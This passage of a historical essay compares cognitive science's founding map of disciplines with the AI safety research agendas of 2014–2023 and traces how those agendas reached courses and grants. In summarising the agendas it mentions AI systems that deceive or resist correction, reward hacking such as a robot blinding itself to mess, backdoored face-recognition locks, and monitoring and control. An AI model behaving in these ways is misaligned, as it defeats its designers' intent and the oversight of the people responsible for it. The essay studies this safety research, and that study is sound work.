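| Authors, *Cognitive Science* | 2008 | Over 50% | Gentner |
| First authors, *Cognitive Science* | 2002 | 64% | 2005 chapter |
| Submissions, *Cognitive Science* | 2002–2006 | 78.0% | Gentner, citing Cooper |
| Submissions, *Cognitive Science* | 2015–2019 | 70.7% | Gentner, citing Cooper |
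| First authors, *Cognition* | 1996–1997 | 69% | 2005 chapter |
| First authors, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* | 1996–1997 | 37% | 2005 chapter |

Psychology's share of submissions had stopped growing, but the share from AI and computer science had fallen from 25.3 to 11.6 percent. Linguistics had risen from 21.3 to 25.2 percent, mostly through psycholinguistics. The three shares add up to about 125 percent in the earlier period and about 108 percent in 2015–2019, so people must have been able to list more than one field. Unless other fields made up the difference, fewer papers were crossing between disciplines, which is more worrying for the field than psychology's share alone.

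Gentner mainly argued that nobody had promised a unified science. She asked two founders of the journal and the society whether they had expected integrated theories. Norman replied that he had never believed there would be a single coherent view of cognition, because no discipline has one. Allan Collins said he had not thought about the question; he and his colleagues had simply wanted a journal for AI, psychology and computational linguistics, which were dealing with related problems. Gentner compared the field to speakers of six different languages working on a common problem. They will not merge their languages, but each can learn one or two of the others.

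Gentner supported this with the history of neural networks. When the networks challenged the symbolic theory in the 1980s, the journal and the conference gave them space, and fierce arguments followed. She thought that a field with a fixed theory would have missed this research. The example is a good one, and it shows that the field can change its theory without breaking up. Her evidence about the founders' intentions is weaker, since both men were recalling their views after forty years and had just read an article that called their field a failure. Other early researchers, including Miller and Johnson-Laird, had hoped for more. Cooper makes a safer claim, that many early researchers never intended integration.

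French (2019), in *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, granted that the field as people defined it in the late 1970s might be dead, but held that cognitive science was alive and had taken a path its founders did not expect. Cognitive neuroscience has succeeded in this unplanned way, but it publishes mostly in its own journals, so its success doesn't show that the society or the degrees are healthy. McShane and colleagues (2019), in *A Response to Núñez et al.'s "What Happened to Cognitive Science?"*, rejected the criteria and described the field as thriving in both research and education. Their objection has some force against the citation counts, which depend heavily on where people publish, but less against the degree requirements, because a field thriving in education should have some idea of what its students need to know.

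Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming Cognitive Science*, took a position between the two sides. He thought the field's mixture of methods gave it strength and that it didn't need to resemble a traditional discipline. But he called the enterprise fragile and warned of its "looming absorption" into psychology, which his own work with Leydesdorff had documented. Ashok Goel, a computer scientist, also accepted that cognitive psychology dominated the field. In *A Cognitive Reformation* (2019), he described efforts at the 2019 conference, which he had helped to chair, to reopen cognitive science to its minority disciplines.

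Núñez's team replied in *For the Sciences They Are A‐Changin'* (2020) that cognitive science had begun as a multidisciplinary field and had stayed one. The commentators who defended pluralism could agree with that, so the remaining dispute was whether staying multidisciplinary counts as failure.

### Replies about the measurements

Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, returned to the subject two decades after his first count. He did not dispute that participation was uneven, but he objected to the clustering. A tree puts each journal on one branch, so it cannot show that an interdisciplinary journal belongs near several. He also noticed that in the team's own trees, the main cognitive science journals had moved closer together over time and farther from the traditional cognitive psychology journals, which does not look like absorption.

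This is a serious problem for one indicator, but the others do not depend on trees. Leydesdorff and Goldstone had also found the move toward psychology using factor analysis, which allows a journal to belong to several groups, and the counts of authors and courses need no clustering.

Schunn also objected to the standard of success that Núñez's team had borrowed from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged research programs by whether a shared core of assumptions kept leading to new discoveries. Schunn argued that this standard suits physics, where introductory courses teach content that physicists settled more than a century ago. Psychologists have studied forgetting since the 1880s and still disagree about why it happens. He also thought that departments were wise to specialize. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute leaned toward psychology, Johns Hopkins toward linguistics and Central European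 University toward neuroscience, so a collapse in neuroscience funding would seriously threaten only one of the three. This explains why the departments differ, but not why none of them had anyone trained in anthropology. Like Miller, Schunn suggested calling the field the cognitive sciences, in the plural.

In *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, Bender (2019) counted articles in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, a journal Núñez's team had left out. The journal publishes groups of articles on chosen topics, and from 2009 to 2018 it published 442 articles on 42 topics. Bender searched the titles and keywords for terms such as "anthropology", "culture" and "folk". She found 37 articles that dealt explicitly with anthropology and another 18 that dealt with culture or used anthropological methods, together about 12 percent of the total. Anthropological considerations came up in 13 of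 the 42 topics.

These figures are much higher than the near zero in *Cognitive Science*, but the journal they come from is not a sample of what cognitive scientists normally do. Its editors look for neglected work and ask the organizers of each topic to include several perspectives. The topic with the most articles was a debate about anthropology's place in cognitive science, so articles about the discipline's absence raised its count. Bender's figures show what editors can achieve by recruiting actively, as she intended, and they do not contradict the affiliation counts.

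### The hexagon as a standard

Núñez's team took their list of founding disciplines from the hexagon in the Sloan report. Gentner disagreed with them about whether cognitive science had failed, but she printed the same hexagon in her reply and quoted the report's definition of the field.

The committee set no target for how many people each discipline should supply, but readers who know only the drawing, with its equal corners, may expect equal participation. Schunn's team used this standard in 1998 when they reported that psychology and computer science dominated the society "rather than being an equal division among the constituent disciplines". If the committee had drawn the three disciplines Miller thought central in the middle and the others at the edge, the near absence of anthropologists and philosophers would look consistent with the original arrangement.

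Collins's account of the journal suggests another standard, since his group had AI, psychology and computational linguistics in mind. By that measure, the journal's greatest loss was its computer scientists, who were the largest group of authors at the start. Anthropology would not count as a loss, because the journal had not included it. The 1978 objective, to discover the mind's capacities and how they appear in the brain, gives a third result. Neuroscientists now pursue much of it with great success, mostly in journals that few people would call cognitive science.

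The hexagon therefore influenced how researchers judged the field more clearly than it influenced hiring or teaching. Those judgments could still lead to changes in both. Goel's conference tried to bring back the minority disciplines, and Bender proposed that the society recommend what a curriculum should include. If a university hired an anthropologist because of such a recommendation, the hexagon would have affected an appointment more than forty years after the committee drew it.

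### Anthropology's corner

In 2012 *Topics in Cognitive Science* published a debate on whether anthropology should be part of cognitive science. Sieghard Beller, Andrea Bender and Douglas Medin, who opened it, wanted to bring the two closer. In "The original sin of cognitive science", Stephen Levinson, an anthropologist who studies language, criticized the field for assuming that human minds work the same way everywhere. Researchers who assume this can experiment on students at their own university, and have little reason to ask an anthropologist what people do elsewhere.

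Bender later gave more practical reasons for the lack of anthropologists. The American Psychological Association had over 118,000 members, and the American Anthropological Association had 10,000. If anthropologists published in *Cognitive Science* at the same rate per head as psychologists, there would be about 50 articles by anthropologists for every 600 by psychologists. The actual number was close to zero, so size explains only part of the gap. Few anthropologists study cognition, and many of those who do work in other departments. Bender has a background in anthropology but works in a department of psychosocial science, so a count of affiliations would not include her as an anthropologist. The society's conference is also too expensive for most anthropologists and comes at the wrong time of year.

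Anthropologists also publish differently. Bender's example is an article by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris on how people in rural Madagascar think about death and ancestors, which *Cognitive Science* published in 2008. More than half of its 51 references were anthropological, but only two of those had appeared in anthropology journals. The rest were in books and other outlets, so the article would hardly register as anthropology in a bibliometric count.

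Bender credits anthropologists with distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can be spread across several people and their tools. On a ship, for example, one sailor takes a bearing, another records it and a third plots it on a chart, and none of them works out the ship's position alone. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist at UC San Diego, developed the theory. Bender argues that later researchers may use such an idea without knowing which discipline it came from. Anthropology has therefore influenced cognitive science without gaining the courses or posts that would train more people to do anthropological research on cognition.

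Anthropology's corner on the hexagon did not bring it those things. Education, child development and the comparison of human and animal minds had no corners, yet Gentner lists all three among the areas that have become more prominent since the early days. The corner probably did help to keep anthropology's absence under discussion. Sociology is missing from the same journals, and its absence may have attracted less attention partly because it had no corner.

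### Training since the census

The society was still discussing the problem in 2025, when it held a roundtable on training. Matt Goldrick, a linguist at Northwestern, argued in his slides, *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field*, that students who learn one discipline at a time make the field less interdisciplinary. He reproduced the page of the 2019 paper that charts degree requirements, so his main evidence about courses was still the 2018 figures.

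He also gave an example of a program without its own department. Its major required 14 courses. Two were specifically for cognitive science students, who could choose about two more of that kind. The program had the equivalent of half a professor to itself. The degree still relied on other departments' courses, more than thirty years after Stillings described degrees that did the same.

Goldrick wanted introductory courses to give students practice moving between disciplines, and advanced courses to require combining them. One of his examples from Northwestern was a 2021 article about smell by the psychologist Asifa Majid. English speakers have few words for smells and struggle to name them, so researchers long believed that people in general are bad at naming smells. But many other languages have large vocabularies for smell, and their speakers name odors easily. The difference might come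 from culture, environment or genes, and students would need some linguistics, anthropology and biology to discuss which.

In another example, Josh Rottman taught an introductory course on morality at Franklin & Marshall College in Pennsylvania. It drew on philosophy, psychology, anthropology, neuroscience and AI, five of the hexagon's six disciplines. A census of required anthropology courses would probably count neither example, although the students in both would have learned some anthropology.

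## The first maps of AI safety research, 2014–2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interviewed Frickel in 2014 about how intellectual movements succeed, and published a map of its own field at the end of that year. Most of the people who mapped AI safety over the next four years worked in AI, one corner of the hexagon, and they listed problems rather than disciplines, as the Sloan committee had done.

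### A theory for machines that did not exist yet

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, wrote about "superintelligent" systems, which are smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field. They expected such a system to compete with people for resources, because more resources make almost any goal easier to reach, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The nonprofit MIRI paid for the work. Soares and Fallenstein wrote mainly for technical readers, including AI scientists, according to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, an announcement on a forum for effective altruists.

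Four of the agenda's six topics concern how to build a system that reliably does what it is meant to do. Research on realistic world models concerns how a system can learn about a world that contains the system itself, since the standard theory treats the two as separate. Decision theory concerns which of the available actions is best. Soares and Fallenstein's example is the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A program that plays against an exact copy of itself will always make the same choice as the copy, yet by standard causal reasoning it should betray. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a system knows but that it has not had time to work out, such as whether a particular 300-digit number is prime. Vingean reflection is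 reasoning about a system more intelligent than oneself, which an AI would need to do to design its own successor safely.

The other two topics are error-tolerant design and value learning. Error-tolerant design would produce systems that let people find and fix their mistakes. Value learning would let a system learn what people value, since nobody can write it all down.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted this theory to come before the machines, and used chess to explain why. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a program searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea explains why practical shortcuts work. One early reader, commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, doubted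 that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capability existed, and said that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. MIRI later gave more attention to existing methods. Its blog post *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine learning, which would take about half of MIRI's time. MIRI renamed the first agenda "Agent Foundations" to tell the two apart.

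MIRI also chose its topics in an unusual way. Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that were tractable, uncrowded and unlikely to receive attention in the normal course of AI research. The Sloan committee drew a line only where joint research already existed, whereas MIRI left out whatever other people were already doing. Its agenda was an attempt to steer the field rather than record it, and a student who read it as a record would have concluded that ordinary machine learning had little to do with AI safety. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a later agenda, notes that MIRI's does not directly address the modeling of human cognition or systems that serve several stakeholders.

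### The broadest map and the 2015 grants

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), written with input from the participants, lists research that could keep AI useful and safe. It first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and was the basis of an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, leads the Future of Life Institute. They wrote for AI researchers and rejected the charge that their agenda was "anti-AI".

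They called the research "by necessity interdisciplinary", and in the short term they meant it. The long-term half is different.

| Area | Short-term questions | Long-term questions |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Which jobs and markets will AI disrupt, which policies would help, and how should governments measure prosperity? | None |
| Law and ethics | Who is liable for a self-driving car? What rules should cover weapons, privacy, machines' choices between harms, and computer scientists' own conduct? | None |
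| Verification | How can engineers prove that a system meets its formal requirements? | How can they do so for systems that modify themselves? |
| Validity | How can they prevent unwanted behavior in a system that meets its requirements? | How can a system learn human concepts and values well enough to act in many domains? |
| Security | How can they prevent manipulation by unauthorized people? | How can they contain a system that may itself be the attacker? |
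| Control | How can people keep meaningful control of a system in operation? | How can they build systems that accept shutdown and don't gather resources? |

Russell and colleagues argued that advanced AI deserved some research now even if it was unlikely, just as homeowners insure against improbable fires. The argument applies to law and economics as much as to computer science. They said their lists of questions were just examples, but the lists included long-term questions only for computer science.

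Their distinction between verification and validity became part of later maps. A verified system comes with a proof of the form "if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, the behavior satisfies the requirements ψ". Suppose φ is that people cross the road only at crosswalks, and ψ is that the car never hits anyone. The proof can be correct and still not protect a person who crosses elsewhere, because φ is false. ψ may also be wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible can dump its dirt and pick it up again, forever. Nobody can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because "beneficial" has no separate formal definition to check it against.

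This map came with research funding. Elon Musk donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to pass on to researchers, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018) counts 37 recipients of the institute's AI grants. They met for a workshop in California in January 2017, and its program includes talks by grant winners on education and on prediction, as well as a panel on how to mentor AI safety researchers. The grants went further than the 2015 document, which has no heading for training such researchers and mentions forecasting only briefly, in its long-term half.

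The grants paid for research, but there is little sign that the document determined which research. The same institute published the priorities and awarded the money, so any match between them may only reflect what its staff already wanted. The list would also have been hard to use as a condition for funding, because it covered everything from tax policy to theorem-proving and was explicitly incomplete. One grant did contribute to the next map by supporting Paul Christiano, who by June 2016 had co-written a much narrower list with five others.

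### A cleaning robot and three ways to fail

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). No foundation commissioned the paper, though Google Brain encouraged them to publish it. Amodei and Olah later helped to found the AI company Anthropic. The paper drew on earlier informal essays about safety by Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. The group wrote for machine-learning researchers and wanted problems that were ready for experiments.

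"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. In an accident, a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps a vague one, and the system produced harmful results that the designer did not expect. The paper sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective function, the formula that scores a system's behavior during training. A designer may also be able to recognize good behavior but find it impractical to check for it often. Even with the right objective, a system may do harm because it learned from too little data, from bad data, or by trial and error.

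These three sources of failure led to five problems, which they illustrated with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| What went wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Avoiding negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room |
| The objective is wrong | Avoiding reward hacking | Turn off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
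| The objective is too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone as it would a candy wrapper |
| The system learns badly | Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The system learns badly | Robustness to distributional shift | Use methods from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Side effects arise because a formula that rewards one thing gives no weight to anything else. A designer can subtract points for a broken vase but cannot list everything a robot might break, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on change. If *s₀* is the state of the room at the start and *sᵢ* its state at a later step, the simplest penalty is the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*). But a robot that keeps this distance small will also resist changes that people make, and might put back a chair that an office worker has just moved. The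 designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, though standing still is not always safe, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Another idea was to penalize influence, measured as the amount of information that the robot's actions could convey to its surroundings. This can understate the effect of an action, since a button that cuts power to a million homes counts for only one bit.

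In reward hacking, a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If a designer notices that cleaner offices use more bleach and rewards a cleaning robot for using it, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues also mentioned an experiment in which a search program meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Soares and Fallenstein had used the same experiment to argue that testing was not enough and that safety needed a formal theory. Amodei and colleagues thought most work on the problem had been theoretical and called for experiments that would provoke reward hacking and test remedies.

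For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment in which a program would learn a simple task, such as balancing a pole, while being shown its reward in only a random 10 percent of attempts. If it learned almost as fast as a program shown every reward, designers could rely on careful human judgments of a small sample. In safe exploration, engineers often wrote rules against known dangers, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground. This works only if engineers can foresee the dangers, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that they could for a system that runs a power grid.

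Distributional shift has the most mathematics. Let *p₀*(*x*) be the share of inputs of type *x* in training and *p\**(*x*) their share in use. If the right answer for each input stays the same, a designer can estimate the error rate in use by giving every training example the weight *p\**(*x*)/*p₀*(*x*). Suppose a speech system gets 2 percent of words wrong in quiet recordings and 30 percent wrong in noisy ones. If 90 percent of the training recordings are quiet, its average error is 4.8 percent. In a café where half the recordings are noisy, each noisy training recording gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each quiet one 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so the estimated error is 16 percent. The method fails if the training data contain no noisy recordings. It also depends on the right answers staying the same, which a designer can't test without labeled data from the café. Amodei and colleagues considered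 distributional shift dangerous because a system could fail without anyone noticing.

Deriving the list from three sources makes it look more complete than it is. The sources overlap, as Amodei and colleagues acknowledged, because an easier substitute for a demanding check is also a wrong objective that a system can game. Safe exploration already had a large literature, which the paper mostly recorded. Much less work existed on side effects and reward hacking, so any influence the list had on research should be easiest to see there.

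### What the word "accident" leaves out

Under this definition, whether a harm counts as an accident depends on what the designer intended. A company's software might choose news stories and learn that outrage attracts clicks. This is reward hacking if the company wanted well-informed readers. But if it wanted clicks, the software is working as intended and there has been no accident, even though readers are just as badly off.

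At the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues listed six related topics that they had left out: privacy (when systems learn from sensitive data), fairness (how to prevent discrimination), security (what an attacker can do to a system), abuse (how to stop people from using a system to attack others), transparency (how to understand what a complicated system is doing) and policy (how to respond to the economic and social consequences). They called this research urgent and promising. Despite being left out here, transparency later became a large part of AI safety.

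They also set their work apart from public discussion of accidents, which had concentrated on superintelligence. They thought such extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and said it had paid little attention to modern machine learning. This resembles Gieryn's boundary-work, except that they did not call the other work unscientific. They needed machine-learning researchers to take accidents seriously, and many of those researchers found talk of superintelligence embarrassing.

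### Crashes, a contest and a cancer adviser

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper from the AI Now Institute at New York University, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with systems that companies had deployed.

Their cases for safe exploration are two fatal car crashes in which people did not use the safety mechanisms they had. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could check recordings of their drivers' behavior but rarely did, and the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida because it could not tell the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any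 moment, so in the technical sense the system was interruptible, but he relied on it too much and did not react.

Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix released viewing records for the contest, and subscribers sued over the exposure of private data. Raji and Dobbe argue that companies knowingly make the choices that cause such harms, at the expense of people with less power. They also include harms from building the systems, such as the collection of millions of faces to train facial recognition and the bad pay of workers who label disturbing images.

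For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe discuss a cancer adviser that the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston built with IBM's Watson, at a cost of $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe write that the advice was often too general to help doctors, and that Watson did not adjust when regulators approved a new drug after a trial with only four lung cancer patients.

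The cases vary in strength. Amodei and colleagues used "exploration" to mean trying out actions to learn from them, which the two cars were not doing. Uber's failure to recognize a pedestrian in an unexpected place looks more like distributional shift. Raji and Dobbe also attribute the end of the Watson project to its rigidity about the new drug, but they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the shutdown. The privacy of Netflix's customers falls under a topic that Amodei and colleagues had named but set aside.

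The crashes are still a serious objection. A better algorithm might have saved both victims, but so might managers who checked on their drivers or a car that made sure its driver was paying attention. A researcher who started from the five problems would have no reason to look for either. Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should study errors in engineering practice, derive safety problems from real cases, and consult the people a system affects as well as its designers. A year later, Dobbe (2025) directed the same argument at the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

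### The case for a narrow list

The best defense of "Concrete Problems" is that its readers could work on the problems it described. A graduate student with a computer could build a simulated room full of vases and test a penalty for breaking them, but could not investigate Uber's management, and reviewers at a machine learning conference would not have known how to judge the result. Amodei and colleagues ended the section on each problem with experiments to try, and expected the basic difficulties to matter more as AI systems improved. If they were right, small experiments in 2016 would also help with the powerful systems that worried MIRI, even if researchers disagreed about superintelligence.

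Some evidence suggests that this worked. In 2017 researchers at the AI company DeepMind published a set of small simulated environments for testing safety, much as the paper had suggested. Four of the paper's five problems have a counterpart among them. In one environment, a program must reach a destination without irreversibly changing its surroundings, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). But three of the DeepMind researchers, Shane Legg, Laurent Orseau and Victoria Krakovna, had commented on a draft of "Concrete Problems", so they may already have had the idea.

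Later writers copied the list freely. The 2021 guide calls the paper a landmark and organizes its section on AI safety around the five problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the cleaning robot to introduce accidents, but it moves the robot from an office to a household and adds the possibility that it covers its eyes with a towel.

Raji and Dobbe's criticism is compatible with this defense if the list is one group's choice of problems within AI safety, but not if it defines the field. Amodei and colleagues wrote that the public often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of accidents, and they put "AI safety", the broader term, in their title. Raji and Dobbe took the narrow meaning to be the accepted one. A more modest title would have prevented some of the dispute but might have attracted fewer readers.

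### A chart of everything and a division into three

Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute tried to put all of this work on one chart in *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017). He wrote it as input for brainstorming at the institute's Beneficial AI conference that January, and hoped to provide a "comprehensive map" for the field. He acknowledged borrowing heavily from both MIRI agendas, the 2015 priorities and "Concrete Problems". The chart has five main branches, which divide into smaller and smaller topics.

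| Branch | What it covers | Approximate pages in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Open questions in mathematics and philosophy about rational agents and ethics | 4 |
| Verification | Proving that a system has the properties its designers specified | 3 |
| Validation | Ensuring that a system that meets its specification behaves well | 19 |
| Security | Protecting a system from attacks, hostile data and misuse | 3 |
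| Control | Keeping a system under human direction, through oversight, monitoring and correction | 5 |

Four of the five branches in Mallah's map come from the computer science part of the 2015 priorities, and the fifth comes mostly from MIRI. The map leaves out the priorities' economics and law. Mallah gives misuse two sentences and calls it "very underexplored".

The chart copied from "Concrete Problems" in detail, including all ten of the remedies that the paper suggests for reward hacking, under nearly the same names, such as "reward capping" and "adversarial blinding". Mallah put safe exploration under "domesticity", within a group of topics about systems that seek power and resources, although a robot that sticks a mop into an electrical outlet while exploring isn't seeking either. The mismatch arose because the exploration problem came from robotics and the concern about power came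 from MIRI and its allies, and the chart combined both in one tree. The 2017 chart was also easier to extend than the hexagon. Anyone could add a new technique under an existing branch, though adding legal topics would have required a new one.

The Future of Life Institute's later map, the *FLI Value Alignment Research Landscape*, covers ethics and governance as well as technical research, because the institute had come to regard the project as interdisciplinary.

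DeepMind's safety team took the opposite approach and reduced the field to three categories. In September 2018 the team's blog opened with a post by DeepMind researchers Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini on "three areas of technical AI safety" (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). Specification means making a system's behavior match its operator's true intentions. Robustness means keeping it within safe limits when conditions change or someone feeds it misleading inputs. Assurance means being able to monitor and control it while it runs. Ortega and Maini expected their views to change, and meant the categories partly as a plan for later posts.

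The simulated environments of 2017 had already given two of these categories a precise meaning. Each environment had a reward function, which the program could see, and a hidden performance function, which measured what the designers wanted. An environment tested specification if the two functions differed, and robustness if they were the same but the program could still fail. By this definition, side effects and reward hacking are problems of specification, while safe exploration and distributional shift are problems of robustness. Scalable oversight is harder to place, because it helps people both to express what they want and to check whether they got it.

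The word "technical" excludes law and policy, and "operator" narrows the subject further. Soares and Fallenstein had wanted systems with beneficial goals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which DeepMind researchers published two months after the blog post, defines the alignment problem as creating agents that act according to the user's intentions. Neither "operator" nor "user" covers a bystander such as the pedestrian in Tempe. The paper builds on the earlier lists from MIRI, Russell and colleagues, and Amodei and colleagues.

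### Where law, social science and security went

The table shows how much room the five maps made for disciplines outside AI.

| Map | Law and social science | Security engineering |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2014 | No topic, apart from some game theory | No topic |
| Research priorities, 2015 | Two of six areas, in the short term only | One of six areas |
| "Concrete Problems", 2016 | Related work | Related work, with a few borrowed techniques |
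| Landscape chart, 2017 | No branch, though some topics concern combining people's preferences | One of five branches |
| DeepMind, 2018 | Outside technical safety | Partly within robustness |

Security engineering had a larger place than law in the first maps because some of its methods can be built into a system. Amodei and colleagues suggested isolating a program from its reward signal in a sandbox, a closed software environment, and planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that raise an alarm if the program exploits them. But they considered attackers only where an attack could teach them something about accidents. Security engineers normally start by asking who wants to break in and why, a question of little use to a field that defines the harm it studies as unintended.

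Although anyone may try to solve a listed problem, a list of problems can exclude disciplines as a map can, because the way a problem is stated usually determines what counts as a solution. Amodei and colleagues observed that avoiding side effects is a substitute for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on other people. An economist might tax the robot's owner for the damage, and a lawyer might make the owner pay for the vase. Either rule could lead the manufacturer to build a more careful robot. In "Concrete Problems", however, a solution is a way to design or train the robot, so neither answer would count, even though the question suits both disciplines. Anthropologists had faced the same difficulty in global change research, where the diagram had no box for their answers.

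The 1978 hexagon gave anthropology a corner, which kept the discipline's absence from cognitive science under discussion. None of the AI safety problem lists after 2015 had a similar marker for what they left out, so Raji and Dobbe had to read accident reports to find out what was missing.

Social scientists who wanted to work on advanced AI soon had their own map, as those in global change research had in the 1980s and 1990s. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute, appeared one month before DeepMind's post. Allan Dafoe was already involved in AI safety, having sat on the prediction panel at the Future of Life Institute's workshop for grant recipients in January 2017.

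## How AI safety maps reached courses, fellowships and grants, 2018–2026

Most of the groups that mapped AI safety between 2014 and 2018 published their lists and left it to others to teach or fund the work. The map that is easiest to trace into courses and grants is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which offered "a new roadmap" for making machine learning (ML) safe. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, turned it into a course within about a year, and in early 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a $20 million grant program in language that closely resembles the paper's.

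Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt worked at UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI. Steinhardt and Schulman had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the four described their new paper as a "revised and expanded collection of concrete problems".

### Four headings

The paper has four headings. Robustness means withstanding unusual events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car, for example, should ignore a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down, even if its training included no such case. Monitoring means spotting hazards and inspecting systems for hidden behavior. For instance, someone might tamper with the training of a face-recognition lock so that it opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry but otherwise works normally.

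Alignment means building systems that pursue people's goals, which are hard to write down. In one boat-racing game, a program got a high score while driving the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Systemic safety concerns the setting in which people use AI. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using ML to repair insecure software and to give political leaders better forecasts in a crisis.

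Hendrycks and colleagues pictured the four areas as slices of Swiss cheese, so that a hazard must pass through a hole in every slice to do harm. They acknowledged that this picture was highly simplified. If each slice stopped nine hazards in ten, and the slices failed independently, one hazard in 10,000 would get through. But the slices would probably not fail independently. Anomaly detection belongs to monitoring but also helps to catch a system that games its objective, so a bad detector would weaken two slices at once.

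The group put distributional shift, one of the five problems of 2016, under robustness, and put side effects and reward hacking under alignment. Safe exploration and scalable oversight no longer had separate places. The group added unexpected capabilities, such as the arithmetic that the language model GPT-3 learned without explicit training. They supported work on policy, privacy and fairness but left these topics out because they expected most of their readers to be technical ML researchers.

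### The author's own course

Hendrycks went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that released his lectures online in 2022. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* lists seven sections, and the middle four use the paper's headings in the same order. The first slide, which *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* quotes, keeps the paper's definitions almost intact. In both, alignment research builds models that "represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values".

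The topics under the headings changed more than the headings did. The paper places honesty, meaning whether a system reports what it believes, under monitoring, but the course places it under alignment. Proxy gaming, as in the boat example, moved from alignment to monitoring. In one version of the course description, the third heading is "Control" instead of "Alignment". One reviewer found the four categories "rather fuzzy", which seems fair given how topics moved between them.

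The course matches the paper because Hendrycks was reusing his own work. Its organizers wanted to reach ML researchers who were not already worried that AI might threaten humanity's survival, and they complained that most existing courses assumed this worry. *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, an advertisement for the 2023 session, offered $500 to anyone who completed eight weeks of about five hours each. A student with a background in deep learning might well have taken the course for the training alone. It is unknown whether many of these students then changed their research, so the course is evidence that the map entered teaching but not that it influenced anyone's research.

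### A government call for proposals

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) is a stronger test because a public agency issued it. NSF ran the program with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. They planned to spend $10 million a year for two years. Small projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

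| Heading in the 2021 paper | Topics in the paper | Lectures in the course | NSF's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Extreme events; attackers | Extreme events; attackers | "robust to extreme events", but protection from attackers out of scope |
| Monitoring | Anomalies; calibration and honesty; backdoors and unexpected capabilities | Anomalies; uncertainty; transparency; backdoors; emergent behavior | "monitoring them for anomalous and unsafe behavior" |
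| Alignment | Specifying and optimizing goals; proxy gaming; unintended consequences | Honesty; power-seeking; machine ethics | No heading; a mention of "competently achieving unintended objectives" |
| Systemic safety | Cyberdefense; forecasting and decisions | Cyberdefense; decisions; cooperation between AI systems | None |

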